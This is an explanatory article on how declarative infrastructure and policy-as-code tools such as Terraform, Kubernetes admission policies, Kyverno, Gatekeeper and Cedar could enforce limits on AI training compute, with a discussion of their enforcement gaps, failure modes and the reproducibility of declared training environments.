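# Declarative infrastructure and policy-as-code for governing AI compute environments

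## What are declarative infrastructure and policy-as-code?

With declarative infrastructure, engineers describe what a computing environment should contain in machine-readable files, and software builds and maintains the environment from those files. With policy-as-code, engineers write rules as executable files, and software checks each proposed change or job against them before it takes effect. Both techniques come from ordinary server and cloud administration, where practitioners usually call declarative infrastructure "infrastructure as code". They matter for AI governance because some of the largest AI models already run on clusters that engineers manage this way. A limit on computing power, or on who may open a model, might therefore become a line in a file that software enforces.

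### What the files describe

An AI data centre consists of many servers, or nodes. Each node holds several accelerators, chips that do many multiplications at once and so suit the arithmetic of neural networks. Nvidia's GPUs (graphics processing units) are the best-known kind. A fast internal network joins the nodes, since accelerators working on one model must constantly exchange partial results. Storage holds the training data and the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Programs arrive as container images. Each image is a fixed package of a program and the libraries it needs, so it can start on any suitable node. Every person and program acts under an identity, an account whose permissions determine what it can read and start.

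AI developers arrange these parts differently for training, evaluation, and serving. In a training cluster, one job can occupy thousands of nodes for weeks, and it saves copies of the weights at intervals so that a broken machine does not erase all its progress. An evaluation sandbox is a closed-off environment in which testers run a model, often with tools such as a command line, to find out what it can do. It uses far fewer accelerators than a training cluster and needs a container image with the test tasks, an identity with few permissions, and a network that lets out little or no traffic. A serving system answers users' requests with many copies of a finished model, and software adds or removes copies as demand changes.

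These need not be separate sets of machines. According to *Amazon EKS enables ultra scale AI/ML workloads with support for 100K nodes*, which AWS, Amazon's cloud business, published about its own product, Anthropic runs its Claude models on clusters that mix Amazon's Trainium accelerators, Nvidia GPUs and ordinary processors for preparing data, and shifts work between uses. AWS's *Amazon EKS now supports up to 100,000 worker nodes per cluster* (2025) gives a maximum of 800,000 GPUs or 1.6 million Trainium chips per cluster, which is eight GPUs or sixteen Trainium chips per node. A cluster that size has too many machines to configure by hand. If one pool serves several purposes, the files largely determine which nodes form a training cluster and which form a serving system.

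### Commands and declarations

Suppose a team needs twenty machines for a set of tests. The older way is to enter commands one by one in a web console or terminal to create a private network, start a machine, attach storage, and start the next machine. Engineers can collect the commands in a script, but the script contains only the steps, so if it stops after twelve machines and somebody reruns it from the start, the team ends up with thirty-two. A declaration describes the intended result, such as twenty machines of a particular type on a particular network. Software compares the declaration with what exists and starts the missing eight machines. If all twenty are still running the next time, it makes no changes.

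What the files state should exist is the desired state. What is in fact running is the actual state, and reconciliation is the work of bringing the actual state into line with the desired one. Simplified, the desired state of a single job might look like this:

```
job: tool-use-test-14
owner: m.kowalski
image: eval-tools, version 3.2
accelerators: 64
outside network: none
```

*A Tiny Overview of Cfengine* (Burgess, 2005), by the author of the early declarative tool CFEngine, formally defines this idea as convergence. Let q be any state a machine might be in, q₀ the state the administrator has declared, and Ô a repair operation. Convergence requires that Ôq = q₀ and Ôq₀ = q₀, so the operation brings the machine from any state to the declared one and then changes nothing. This is a stronger condition than idempotence, Ô² = Ô, which requires only that doing something twice has the same effect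 as doing it once. An operation that does nothing, for example, is idempotent but repairs nothing. In practice a single run may not be enough, because something can interfere partway through. Burgess claims that repeated runs will eventually reach the declared state, in whatever order the repairs happen, as long as the repairs are independent of one another.

### The loop: write, review, compare, apply, check again

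Terraform, a HashiCorp tool, goes through the cycle in distinct steps, and a person can intervene between any two of them. An engineer edits the configuration files. A version control system, typically Git, keeps every past version with its author, date and reason for the change. Careful teams require a colleague to read and approve the edit before merging it into the main copy.

Terraform next produces a plan. According to HashiCorp's *terraform plan command*, it reads the current state of existing objects, compares the configuration with it, and proposes actions that would make the two match. The plan alone changes nothing in the cloud, but it lets a reviewer see an edit's consequences as well as its text. Even a one-line edit can have large consequences. In an example in HashiCorp's *Detecting and Managing Drift with Terraform*, changing the line that names a server's disk image leads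 Terraform to destroy the server and build another.

The apply command then carries out the actions. Someone else may have changed the same system in the meantime, so HashiCorp advises reviewing the final plan before applying it. Engineers can also save a plan to a file and have Terraform execute that file. After the apply, Terraform does not check the system again until a person or a scheduled process next runs it.

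Kubernetes, an open-source system that runs containers across many machines, has no such pause. *Controllers*, a page of the project's documentation, compares a controller to a thermostat, which keeps switching the heating on and off to reach the temperature a person has set. A controller is a program that runs in an endless loop to bring one kind of object to its desired state. For example, when an engineer submits a job, the desired state is that the job be complete. The job controller instructs the API server to create pods, which are small groups of containers that run together. The API server is the entrance to the cluster's control plane, the part that receives requests and decides what runs where. The controller leaves the work itself to other components, which choose nodes for the pods and start them, and it marks the job finished when the work is done. Because machines keep failing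 and controllers keep making repairs, a cluster may never reach a stable state, which its designers consider normal.

Engineers often use Terraform to order machines, networks and accounts from a cloud provider, and Kubernetes to run jobs on them. Kubernetes continuously adjusts the live system to match the desired state held by its API server, but this does not guarantee that anyone has reviewed that state. A person with enough permissions can change it with one command that no colleague has read. The OpenGitOps principles, from a group whose founding members include Amazon, GitHub and Red Hat, address this by keeping the desired state in versioned storage with its complete history. Software agents fetch it from there and continuously correct the live system to match. A manual change to anything the agents manage should then last only until their next pass.

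### Drift

Drift is a difference between actual and desired state that nobody recorded as a change. HashiCorp's *Manage resource drift* gives an example. An engineer uses Terraform to build a server whose firewall settings allow remote logins. She then manually creates other settings, which allow web traffic from any address, and attaches them to the server in place of the declared ones. Her Terraform files still describe a server that accepts remote logins, but the real one no longer does. Terraform's "refresh-only" mode, which reports outside changes without proposing to undo them, lists the swap. An ordinary apply would try to reverse it.

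Whether it helps to reverse an engineer's change depends on why they made it. Yang, Guan and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Reconciliation with AI Agents*, drew on interviews with a major cloud provider and found that engineers mostly bypassed the files for good reasons, such as making an urgent repair during an outage, experimenting with performance settings, or adding logging to trace a fault. If nobody copies the urgent repair back into the files, the next routine apply removes it and the outage may return. Drift can also come from automated scaling, or from bugs that create a resource with wrong attributes and report no error, according to *RIVA* (2026), a paper on detecting drift with language models.

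Terraform detects drift only in the resources it manages, which is the most serious gap in using these files for governance. If someone starts a group of GPU servers by hand, the next plan shows no changes. Terraform can also miss drift in managed resources, because one setting makes it ignore chosen attributes. In HashiCorp's older guide to drift, Terraform with this setting on reported that the infrastructure was up to date although the server's disk image differed from the one in the file.

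Cloud providers' logs hold a fuller record of changes. Yang and colleagues point out that consoles, scripts and Terraform all call the provider's programming interface, and that the large providers log those calls. Their system, NSync, uses a language model to read the logs and update the files to match what happened. In 372 cases of drift that the researchers staged across five Terraform projects, NSync succeeded 97% of the time with three attempts and 80% with one, compared with 71% and 49% for an off-the-shelf Claude agent. This is useful, but it reverses reconciliation by changing the files to match the infrastructure. If a manual change broke a rule, the updated files will contain the same violation.

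Drift alerts may also go unread. Bhagvanthakur (2026), in *Demo*, sorted drift into four levels of risk and reports that filtering by level cut alerts by 73% across more than 150 Terraform workspaces on Amazon's cloud while keeping 94% of the changes that mattered for security. This result comes from the author's own test, and the filter dropped the other 6% of those changes, which a security team would presumably want to see.

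### Rules that judge the files

A declaration can match the cluster exactly and still describe something that should not exist. Policy-as-code adds a second set of files, which contain rules for checking the declarations. For example, a rule might require every job to have a named owner. The test job above passes, but if its owner line is deleted, a policy engine, the program that evaluates requests against rules, returns a denial and the job never starts. *An Empirical Study of Policy-as-Code Adoption in Open-Source Software Projects* (Foalem, Khomh and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar rule: every server in a Terraform plan must carry a tag that names its environment, so that the company can audit it and track its cost. Because the engine reads the plan, it can flag a server that lacks the tag before the server is created. The paper adds that an engine may also return a warning, which lets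 the request through. The owner rule checks only that the owner line is filled in, not that the person named there, M. Kowalski, knows about the job.

Keeping the rules in separate files lets the people responsible for them write, review and update them without rebuilding the software. Open Policy Agent's *Philosophy*, the rationale for a widely used policy engine, criticises programmers' frequent practice of embedding rules in the software they govern. In an AI company, the security staff could maintain the owner rule while researchers maintain the job files, and version control would keep a history of both.

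Outsiders cannot easily tell how much AI work runs under such rules. Foalem and colleagues examined 399 public code repositories that used at least one of nine policy tools. Open Policy Agent appeared in 29% of them, more than any other tool. Documentation projects made up 37% of the sample, machine-learning operations 1% and AI research 0.2%, or one repository. The sample consists of open-source projects, so it would not include a laboratory's private files.

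Burgess introduced CFEngine at Oslo in 1993 to "document desired state, rather than change algorithms" (Burgess, *Cfengine some facts*), and he noted that many users employed it only to install machines and never to repair them. Puppet (2005) took the same approach to configuring servers. Terraform (2014) extended declaration from the contents of a machine to the machines themselves, which customers could by then rent from a cloud provider. Kubernetes, which Google released as open-source software the same year, continuously reconciled a whole cluster with its declared state. Open Policy Agent followed in 2016 with a general engine for rules. Burgess used "policy" to mean the description of the intended state, whereas in policy-as-code it means the rules that software uses to check such descriptions.

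### Whom a rule may bind

Asking whether policy-as-code can enforce a limit is asking too little, because the answer depends on whom the limit is meant to bind.

Policy-as-code may bind a company's own staff and the AI agents that work for them. Most of the practical writing is about this case. CNCF, the industry foundation that hosts Kubernetes, recommends policy-as-code for checking what AI coding assistants produce. It considers policy engines good at enforcing clear yes-or-no rules, such as requiring every container image to be signed. For less clear-cut changes, it recommends adding reviews by language models and people. Enforcement is most plausible in this case because the company can deny employees and agents permission to edit the rules.

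A policy written as code may bind a cloud provider's customers. Open Policy Agent's example of a question for a policy engine is "Can I add compute capacity?", which a cloud service might have to answer. Customers cannot rewrite the provider's rules, but those rules cover only what they rent from that provider.

The rule may instead bind the developer company itself, as when a government or the company's own published commitment limits the computing power that goes into a model. The files and the engine can be the same as before, but now the company bound by the rule employs the administrators who can edit it, exempt a job from it or switch the engine off. One of CFEngine's founding principles was that no outsider may send a machine instructions and that the local system always has final control. That suits an administrator who looks after her own machines, but it doesn't help an outsider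 who wants to constrain her employer. Such an outsider needs some reason to believe that the company cannot, or at least did not, rewrite the rule.

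## How does a policy engine decide whether an AI job may run?

Even a rule that nobody tries to evade has limits, because software applies it only at certain moments and to certain information. Suppose a researcher wants 1,024 GPUs to train a model on a Kubernetes cluster. She asks for 128 pods, each on a node with eight GPUs, by sending the API server this file:

```
apiVersion: batch/v1
kind: Job
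metadata:
  name: pretrain-0417
  namespace: language-models
  labels:
    run-number: run-0417
    queue: pretraining
spec:
  parallelism: 128
  completions: 128
  template:
    spec:
      restartPolicy: Never
      containers:
      - name: trainer
        image: registry.example/trainer@sha256:9f2c...
        resources:
          limits:
            nvidia.com/gpu: 8
```

The characters after the @ sign are the start of the image's digest, a fingerprint that software computes from the image's contents. A digest always refers to the same program, while an image name such as `trainer:latest` may refer to a different one tomorrow. Jobs wait in the queue for a share of the cluster's GPUs. The run number refers to an entry in the example company's register of training runs.

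### The path of the request

The API server first identifies who sent the request. According to the Kubernetes documentation, administrators can configure several ways to prove identity, such as certificates and tokens, and the server tries each until one succeeds. If none does, it rejects the request with error code 401. Every later step relies on the username established here, so anyone who steals the researcher's token can submit the job as her.

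The server then checks authorization, which is whether this user may perform this action on this kind of object. Here, the action is creating a job in the namespace `language-models` (a namespace is a named division of a cluster, often one per team). A cluster can have several authorization modules, and permission from any one of them is enough. If none of them grants permission, the server returns code 403. The modules check the user, the action and the type of object, but not the contents of the job, so authorization alone would let a researcher who may start a job with one GPU also start one with 1,024.

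Admission control reads the job, using modules called admission controllers that run in two phases. Mutating controllers, which may change the job, run first. According to the Kubernetes documentation, the built-in ones mostly add missing settings. LimitRanger, for instance, can add a default processor request to pods that lack one. An optional controller adds the setting that lets pods run on nodes that administrators have reserved for GPU work. A company can add its own controllers as webhooks, which are services outside the API server that the server calls during the check. One of these might put a job without a queue into a default queue. Any mutating controller can also refuse the job.

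Validating controllers run next and can only accept or reject a request. They run after all changes have been made because a later change could replace an approved image with another. A single rejection in either admission phase ends the request, whereas in authorization a single approval lets it through. Requests that only read data skip admission, so preventing someone from viewing another team's job files has to happen at authorization.

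If every controller allows the job, the API server checks that the file is well formed and writes it to the cluster's database. The job now exists, but nothing runs yet. The job controller then sends the API server requests to create 128 pods, and each request goes through authentication, authorization and admission under the controller's identity, not the researcher's. A quota on GPUs applies to the pods, so the cluster can accept the job and then reject some of the pods it needs.

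The scheduler then looks for a node with eight free GPUs for each pod, and a pod that fits nowhere waits. By default it places pods one at a time, so it may place 100 of the 128 and leave their 800 GPUs idle until there is room for the rest. This is one reason clusters use queueing software, such as the Kueue add-on, which can hold back a whole job until enough GPUs are free. The scheduler does not check again whether the job obeys the company's rules.

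### A rule for training jobs

Kubernetes has its own engine for such rules, ValidatingAdmissionPolicy, which runs inside the API server. According to Kubernetes' *Validating Admission Policy*, each condition is an expression in the Common Expression Language (CEL), and a job meets the condition if the expression evaluates to true. The policy below requires a registered run number, an image with a digest, and an approved queue. It leaves out the header, which names the policy and restricts it to jobs.

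```
failurePolicy: Fail
validations:
- expression: "object.metadata.labels['run-number'] in params.data"
  message: "run number not in register"
- expression: "object.spec.template.spec.containers.all(c,
    c.image.matches('@sha256:[a-f0-9]{64}$'))"
  message: "image has no digest"
- expression: "object.metadata.labels['queue'] in
    ['pretraining', 'evaluation']"
  message: "queue not approved"
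```

Here `object` is the submitted job and `params` is a separate settings object that holds the register, so the security staff can register a run without changing the rule. The policy has no effect until another object, the binding, applies it to chosen parts of the cluster and specifies what happens when a job violates it.

If the register contains run-0417, the researcher's job meets all three conditions and her terminal reports `job.batch/pretrain-0417 created`. Suppose she then changes the image to `registry.example/trainer:latest` and submits the job under a new name. The server refuses:

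```
ValidatingAdmissionPolicy 'training-jobs.example.com' with binding
'training-cluster.example.com' denied request: image has no digest
```

If a job has no labels, the first expression looks up a label that does not exist, which produces an error instead of true or false. With `failurePolicy: Fail`, the server treats errors as refusals. With `Ignore`, it would skip the two conditions that rely on labels, and an unlabelled job with a proper digest would start. The binding has a similar setting for a missing register. Deleting the register blocks all training jobs if this setting is `Deny` and the failure policy is `Fail`, but switches the whole rule off if the setting is `Allow`.

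The policy has gaps that its author might not notice. It checks the job's main containers but not its "init" containers, which run first and can have their own images. It applies only to jobs, so somebody with permission to create pods directly can avoid it. Even ImagePolicyWebhook, an optional Kubernetes controller built to check images, does not cover images that a pod mounts as storage. The register check confirms only that the number exists, so two jobs could both use the same number, run-0417, and take up 2,048 GPUs between them.

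Open Policy Agent, the general engine introduced earlier, has its own language, Rego. Authors of admission rules in Rego usually describe the violation and not the requirement:

```
deny contains msg if {
  some c in input.request.object.spec.template.spec.containers
  not regex.match(`@sha256:[a-f0-9]{64}$`, c.image)
  msg := sprintf("%s: image has no digest", [c.name])
}
```

Each container that fits the description adds a message to the `deny` set, and an empty set means no objection. The researcher can therefore see all her mistakes at once. But a Rego rule that refers to a missing field usually has no result, and a `deny` rule adds no message in that case. For example, a rule that denies jobs in the queue `scratch` has no effect on a job without a queue.

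### Six engines compared

The engines differ mainly in where they sit, because their position determines what information they receive.

| Engine | Where it sits | What it can read | How rules combine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Policy Agent | Wherever a program calls it: a cluster, a build pipeline, a web service | Any structured data the caller sends, plus data loaded beforehand | The author of the rules decides |
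| Gatekeeper | Kubernetes admission, as a webhook | The request, plus copies of cluster objects that administrators select | One violation blocks; otherwise the request passes |
| Kyverno | Kubernetes admission, as a webhook; also pipelines and scans of existing objects | The request, other cluster objects, replies from outside services | One violation of an enforcing rule blocks; otherwise the request passes |
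| ValidatingAdmissionPolicy | Inside the API server | The request, the object's earlier version, its namespace, a settings object, the user's permissions | Every matching rule must pass; with no matching rule the request passes |
| Sentinel | HashiCorp's products, including Terraform between plan and apply | In Terraform, the plan, the configuration and the recorded state | Each policy is advisory, or mandatory with or without the possibility of an override |
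| Cedar | Inside an application | The user, the action, the object and whatever context the application supplies | Refusal unless a permission applies; a prohibition overrides any permission |

Sentinel would act earlier, when an engineer uses Terraform to order the 128 nodes from a cloud provider, and would never receive the researcher's job. A company that wanted to control both how many GPUs it rents and what runs on them would need rules in at least two places.

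The table's last column matters as much as the others. Admission rules are a list of objections, and a request to which nobody has thought to object goes through. If a team starts to use a new type of training workload, rules written for ordinary jobs do not apply to it until somebody extends them. Cedar, a language that AWS developed for access decisions, works the other way round:

```
permit (principal in Group::"researchers",
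        action == Action::"startJob", resource)
when { resource.queue == "pretraining" };

forbid (principal, action == Action::"startJob", resource)
unless { resource has runNumber };
```

The `permit` rule lets a researcher start a job in the pretraining queue. A job without a run number stays blocked no matter how many permissions are added later, because one applicable `forbid` overrides them all. No rule mentions guests, so a guest from another department cannot start anything. Refusing by default is safer when limiting something dangerous, because a forgotten case leads to a refusal, but somebody must write a permission for every legitimate use.

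According to Kyverno's *validating policy*, Kyverno can look up other objects in the cluster or call an outside service, and it supports detailed exceptions, none of which the built-in policies offer. It also extends rules about pods to the controllers that create them, which would close one of the gaps in the example. The built-in engine, however, needs no separate service that could fail. In *Use of admission policy* (2026), the engineers behind GOV.UK, the British government's website, acknowledged that the built-in policies were simpler, faster and more reliable, but decided to keep Gatekeeper because their team already knew Rego, expected to use Open Policy Agent elsewhere, and wanted fewer languages to remember. Familiarity is a reasonable criterion, since a rule protects little if its maintainers cannot read it.

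### When the engine does not answer

A webhook can crash or lose its network connection. By default, the API server waits ten seconds for a reply, according to Kubernetes' *Dynamic Admission Control*. After that, the server either blocks the request (failing closed) or lets it through (failing open). Kubernetes blocks by default, both for webhooks and for errors in its built-in policies.

Companies often confuse this setting with the one that determines what happens when a working engine finds a violation. Red Hat's *ValidatingAdmissionPolicy [admissionregistration.k8s.io/v1]* states that the failure policy covers errors and invalid definitions, and does not apply to conditions that evaluate to false. Tools have different defaults for both settings.

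| Tool | If the engine fails | If a job breaks a rule |
|---|---|---|
| ValidatingAdmissionPolicy | Blocks | The binding must say: deny, warn or record |
| Gatekeeper | Lets through | Blocks |
| Kyverno | Blocks | Lets through and reports |
| Open Policy Agent | The calling program decides | The calling program decides |
| Cedar | The calling application decides; Cedar skips a rule that produces an error | Refuses |

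Gatekeeper's *Customizing Admission Behavior* explains that its developers cannot know how reliable a given cluster is, and describes the choice as a direct tradeoff between availability and enforcement. Kyverno blocks requests by default when its webhook fails to respond, according to its *Policy Settings* for version 1.12. But in the *Policy Settings* for version 1.8, violating a rule produces only a report unless the rule's author asks for enforcement. Course notes from KodeKloud, a training company, give the same default for the newer rule format. A company that writes the training rule for Kyverno and keeps these defaults could therefore find that Kyverno admits jobs that violate the rule, yet blocks jobs when Kyverno itself is down.

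Cedar's error handling can undermine a limit. If a `forbid` rule refers to an attribute that a job lacks, the rule produces an error and Cedar skips it, so a matching `permit` rule can allow the job. Cedar's validator finds most such errors in advance if policy writers run it with a description of their data.

Blocking every request when the policy engine is down can stop a cluster from repairing itself. Gatekeeper's *Failing Closed* describes a deadlock that begins when somebody deletes every node, which also removes Gatekeeper's servers. Adding a new node requires Gatekeeper's approval, but Gatekeeper cannot run without a node. The consultancy Jetstack reported a similar outage, which iximiuz Labs' *Lesson in Kubelings* retells. An automatic repair replaced the nodes running a webhook, and while the webhook was down, the API server rejected every change, including those needed to restart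 it. In a training cluster, such a lockout could also stop a run already in progress, because a pod that crashes during the lockout cannot be replaced and the other pods have to wait for it.

Styra, the company that founded Open Policy Agent, therefore advises in *Fail Open Mitigation* against failing closed for any webhook that applies to all types of object. It recommends letting requests through when such a webhook fails and monitoring for violations afterwards. Siemens Healthineers' *policy enforcement* describes a Kubernetes distribution that follows the first half of this advice by installing Kyverno with every webhook set to fail open. The distribution installs no rules, so Kyverno has no effect until somebody writes some. An auditor therefore can't conclude that a company enforces any rules just because it runs Kyverno.

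If a limit on large training runs is a narrow, built-in rule, it can fail closed without most of the danger that Styra warns about. The example policy applies only to new or changed jobs, so an error in it would delay training runs but not affect nodes or system services. It also runs inside the API server, so it doesn't depend on a separate service that could become unavailable.

### Exemptions and audit mode

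Most clusters exempt some requests from their rules. Kubernetes' own examples skip requests from nodes, which would otherwise trigger the check constantly. Another example lets users with a "break-glass" permission bypass one named webhook in an emergency. ImagePolicyWebhook can also send the service behind it a note in which the submitter claims an emergency and gives a ticket number. Kubernetes does not verify the note, so anyone can claim an emergency unless the service checks the ticket.

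Gatekeeper lets administrators exempt a whole namespace by labeling it. Anyone allowed to label a namespace could otherwise use this to bypass every rule inside it, so Gatekeeper runs a second webhook that checks these labels. This webhook fails closed by default, while the main one fails open. An outage of the second webhook does less harm because it receives only changes to namespaces.

Kubernetes exempts the objects that configure webhooks from webhooks, so that an administrator can always delete a faulty one and restore the cluster. The exemption also lets a malicious administrator delete a working one. *KEP-5793*, a proposal to change Kubernetes, calls this the self-protection gap and notes that a new cluster enforces no admission rules until somebody creates them. It proposes loading some rules from files on the API server's disk before the server accepts any requests. Nobody could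 alter these rules through the API, and they could protect other rules from deletion. The first, experimental version is off by default, and a person with access to the server's disk could still edit the files.

In audit-only mode, the engine records violations and lets the jobs run. This is a sensible way to introduce a rule because it shows which legitimate jobs the rule would have stopped, but administrators may never go on to enforce it. With the built-in engine, an administrator can choose to warn the user, write the violation to the audit log, or both.

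Gatekeeper and Kyverno also scan existing objects, so they catch some of what got through while the webhook was down. Kyverno scans again when someone adds or changes a rule. The built-in engine has no such scan, so a new rule does not flag jobs that started before it took effect. Gatekeeper cannot audit deletions, because the object is gone. For the same reason, scans miss a short job that someone removes before the next scan.

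### What happens after admission

Admission control acts on requests to the API server, and a running training program does its calculations, reads files and connects to other machines without going through that server. The digest guarantees that the researcher's container starts from a known image, but the program in that image may later download and run new code. Likewise, a job in the evaluation queue can train a model. A rule can refuse the researcher's request to open a command line inside a running container, because that request passes through the API server. Once the connection is open, no admission rule applies to the commands she types.

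Runtime enforcement applies rules while the program runs. Linux, the operating system on most cluster nodes, can cap a container's memory and block chosen system calls (requests from a program to the operating system). Network policies restrict which addresses a pod may contact. Tools such as Falco watch system calls and raise an alarm when the calls match a suspicious pattern, and Tetragon can also kill the process.

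Policy engines have begun to check individual requests. Kyverno has an authorization server that works with Envoy, a proxy that relays network traffic between programs. Envoy sends a description of each incoming request to the server, which evaluates it against rules written in CEL and allows or refuses it. A company could use this to decide, call by call, which programs may query a model. *Extending Kubernetes policy enforcement to runtime security for AI workloads* (CNCF, 2026) addresses the same problem for AI jobs.

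These tools can enforce a limit such as "this sandbox may not contact the internet" fairly well, provided all traffic passes through them. They are much less able to determine what a training run is for. Linux can detect that a process is using a GPU, but system-call filters cannot inspect the calculations on the chip. In large clusters, the accelerators often exchange data over network hardware that bypasses the operating system. A runtime rule could therefore stop the researcher's job from sending files to an outside address, but it could not determine whether the model in training is the one she registered.

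### What a proof about the rules can show

Formal analysis checks rules against every possible request at once, instead of testing them on a few sample jobs. The analyst translates the rules into a logical formula and gives it to a solver, a program that searches for values that make the formula true or proves that none exist.

The most useful question is often whether a change has loosened the rules. Let A(x) be true if the old rules allow request x, and B(x) if the new rules do. The solver looks for a request x such that

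B(x) ∧ ¬A(x),

that is, one that the new rules allow and the old ones did not. If no such x exists, the new rules are at most as permissive as the old. If one does, the solver returns it as an example. Suppose an engineer replaces "the queue is pretraining or evaluation" with "the queue is not scratch", expecting the same effect. The solver might return a job in a queue called `test`, which the old rule would have refused. A reviewer who read the new line quickly could easily miss this.

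*Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT* (Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, 2018) describes Zelkova, a tool that uses automated reasoning to analyse AWS customers' access policies. A typical question is whether a policy makes stored data public. The problem is PSPACE-complete, so some policies could in principle take impractically long to analyse, but AWS ran the tool many millions of times a day.

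AWS wrote Zelkova for a policy language that already existed. *Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) presents a language designed with the analysis in mind. Cedar has no loops, for example, and is simple enough to have a sound and complete translation into logic, so whatever the analysis proves is true of the rules, and any counterexample it finds is a real one. The team also modelled the language in Lean, a system for writing proofs that a computer checks, and proved properties such as that a prohibition always overrides a permission. Companies run a separate engine written in Rust. The team tests it against the Lean model on large numbers of random inputs, which makes disagreement between the two unlikely but does not rule it out.

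Formal analysis cannot show that a rule matches its author's intent. A solver can prove that no job without a run number will start, but the proof still holds if the company gives run numbers to anyone who asks. The analysis also assumes that the facts in each request are true and that the cluster consults the engine, so the proof doesn't cover a namespace that an administrator has exempted. Formal analysis is therefore best at catching unintended changes to a rule that people have already agreed on.

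### How widely companies use these engines

Foalem and colleagues searched Google in March 2025 for tools to include in their study of public repositories. They found 28 in the first 100 results and kept the nine that were open source and existed mainly to express policies. They then searched GitHub for files typical of each tool and found 5,942 repositories after removing duplicates. Filtering these by size, popularity and activity in 2024 left the 399 in the study.

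Open Policy Agent appeared in 29% of the repositories, not far ahead of Kyverno at 21% and Pulumi at 20%, but it accounted for 62% of all policy files. Gatekeeper appeared in 16% of the repositories, Sentinel in 5% and Cedar in 4%. About 85% of the projects used a single tool.

The researchers also sorted a sample of 373 policy files by purpose. A language model proposed a category for each file, and two researchers reviewed its proposals. Security rules made up 65.4% and compliance rules 21.3%. Cost control, which includes quotas and limits on computing capacity, was the least common of the five categories, although some resource limits fell under security. These results suggest that people mostly use these tools to prevent insecure configurations and seldom to limit a project's computing power.

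Six of the study's repositories, or 1%, were for machine-learning operations, the work of training, deploying and monitoring models. They had a median of four contributors. The study did not include the private configurations of the large AI developers. Its nine tools also did not include ValidatingAdmissionPolicy, Kubernetes' own engine, so it would have missed even a public project that relied on that engine. CNCF's *Cloud Native Computing Foundation Announces Kyverno's Graduation* (2026) names eight organisations that publicly rely on Kyverno, including Bloomberg, LinkedIn and Spotify, but none of them develops leading AI models.

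## How reproducible does a declared environment make training and serving?

Suppose the cluster accepts the researcher's job, `pretrain-0417`, and a year later an auditor wants to know whether the company trained its model as the job file specifies. He has the file, so the obvious test is to run it again. Engineers use "reproducible" to mean three different things, and what he can conclude from a second run depends on which meaning applies.

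Reproducibility can mean that someone can rebuild the environment, with the same programs in the same versions on the same kind of machine. It can also mean that a rerun gives similar results, such as a model whose test scores fall within the usual spread between runs, or that it gives identical bits, so that every weight in the two models matches exactly.

Declarations are largely enough to rebuild an environment. They also help produce similar results, because someone with the same code, data and settings will usually end up with a comparable model. They are not enough on their own to produce bit-identical results, which would help an auditor most. If two models are bit-identical, the auditor can confirm it by comparing two short hashes, even when the models have billions of weights. If they are only similar, the auditor has to decide how much difference is innocent, and a dishonest developer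 can hide changes within that margin.

### What a training run depends on

The job file fixes less than it seems to. It identifies the image by digest and requests 128 pods with eight GPUs each, but it leaves out the type of GPU, the driver, the data and the random seed. A fuller declaration would pin all of these:

| Ingredient | How engineers pin it | What can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Container image | Digest in the job file | Code that the program downloads after it starts |
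| Software packages | Lock file with the exact version and hash of each package | Anything a build script fetches without consulting the lock file |
| Driver and firmware | Versions in the files that declare the nodes | Firmware that a cloud provider updates |
| Training code | Git commit identifier | Edits that nobody committed |
| Data | Hash of a fixed snapshot | The order in which the job reads it |
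| Configuration | Versioned file, with its hash in the run's record | Values typed on the command line that override the file |
| Random seeds | Numbers in the configuration | The random numbers that different hardware derives from one seed |
| Cluster layout | Type and number of GPUs, and how they divide the work | Which physical nodes the scheduler picks |

A container image includes the libraries that a training program uses, but the GPU driver comes from the node. The same image digest can therefore run with different drivers.

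The data row is also harder than it looks. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company Gensyn trained a language model so that outsiders could check every step. It notes that ordinary data loaders change the order of the training examples when the number of GPUs changes. A run that loses a node and continues on fewer machines would therefore see its data in a different order. Gensyn instead defined one numbered sequence of text windows that depends only on the seed and the dataset. With R workers, worker r takes every window m for which m mod R = r. Adding machines changes which worker processes a window, but each step still uses the same windows.

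Engineers must also switch off optimisations that trade repeatability for speed. *Unlearning at Scale* (2025), which uses exact replay to remove the influence of particular training examples, fixes the seeds of four software components, requests PyTorch's strict deterministic mode, and resets the random generators for every small batch. According to the documentation for PyTorch, the most common framework for training neural networks, results may still differ between releases, platforms or devices.

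Serving needs a longer list of conditions. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) adds the exact bytes of the prompt, the numerical format of the weights, the state of the server's caches, and the other requests processed at the same time. According to the paper, these controls are necessary but don't guarantee reproducibility. They are mainly useful for diagnosis, because when two runs give different results, an engineer can see which known conditions differed.

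### Where the software came from

A digest identifies an image but doesn't show who built it or from what code. Build provenance records the source and the process that produced the software. The *Build* page of Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA), an industry framework, defines four levels for such records. Level 0 requires nothing. Level 1 requires the record to exist, which helps against mistakes. Level 2 requires a hosted build platform to generate and sign it, so that later tampering can be detected. Level 3 requires a hardened platform, to guard against tampering during the build. Version 1.2 of SLSA also has levels for the source code, which cover its history and the technical controls on changing it.

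The open-source project Sigstore makes signing images easier. An engineer or build system proves its identity, receives a certificate that lasts a few minutes, and signs the image with it, so nobody has to guard a long-lived secret key. Sigstore records the signature in a public log. An admission rule can refuse images without a valid signature.

A signature shows the auditor who vouches for the image. If the company owns the build platform, it is vouching for its own build. With bit-for-bit reproducible builds, the auditor doesn't have to rely on the company's word, because several independent parties can build the same source code and compare hashes. An attacker would then have to compromise all of them.

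Nix, a package manager, goes further towards reproducibility than most tools. It treats a package as a function of its inputs: the source code, the build script and every dependency. It stores the result in a directory whose name contains a hash of those inputs, and it builds in a sandbox that hides anything the author did not declare. *Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale?* (Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann, 2025) tested many users' belief that this guarantees identical bits. The study rebuilt 709,816 packages from 17 snapshots of Nix's package collection, dating from 2017 to 2023, and compared each result with the copy the project had built at the time.

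In every snapshot, over 99% of the packages still built. Between 69% and 91% were bit-for-bit identical, apart from a dip in 2020, and the trend was upward. The most common cause of differences that the researchers could detect automatically was an embedded build date, which appeared in about 15% of the non-matching packages. Their four automatic checks together explained only a fifth of the mismatches. The study took each package's dependencies from the project's archive of finished builds, so it does not show that someone could rebuild the whole collection from source.

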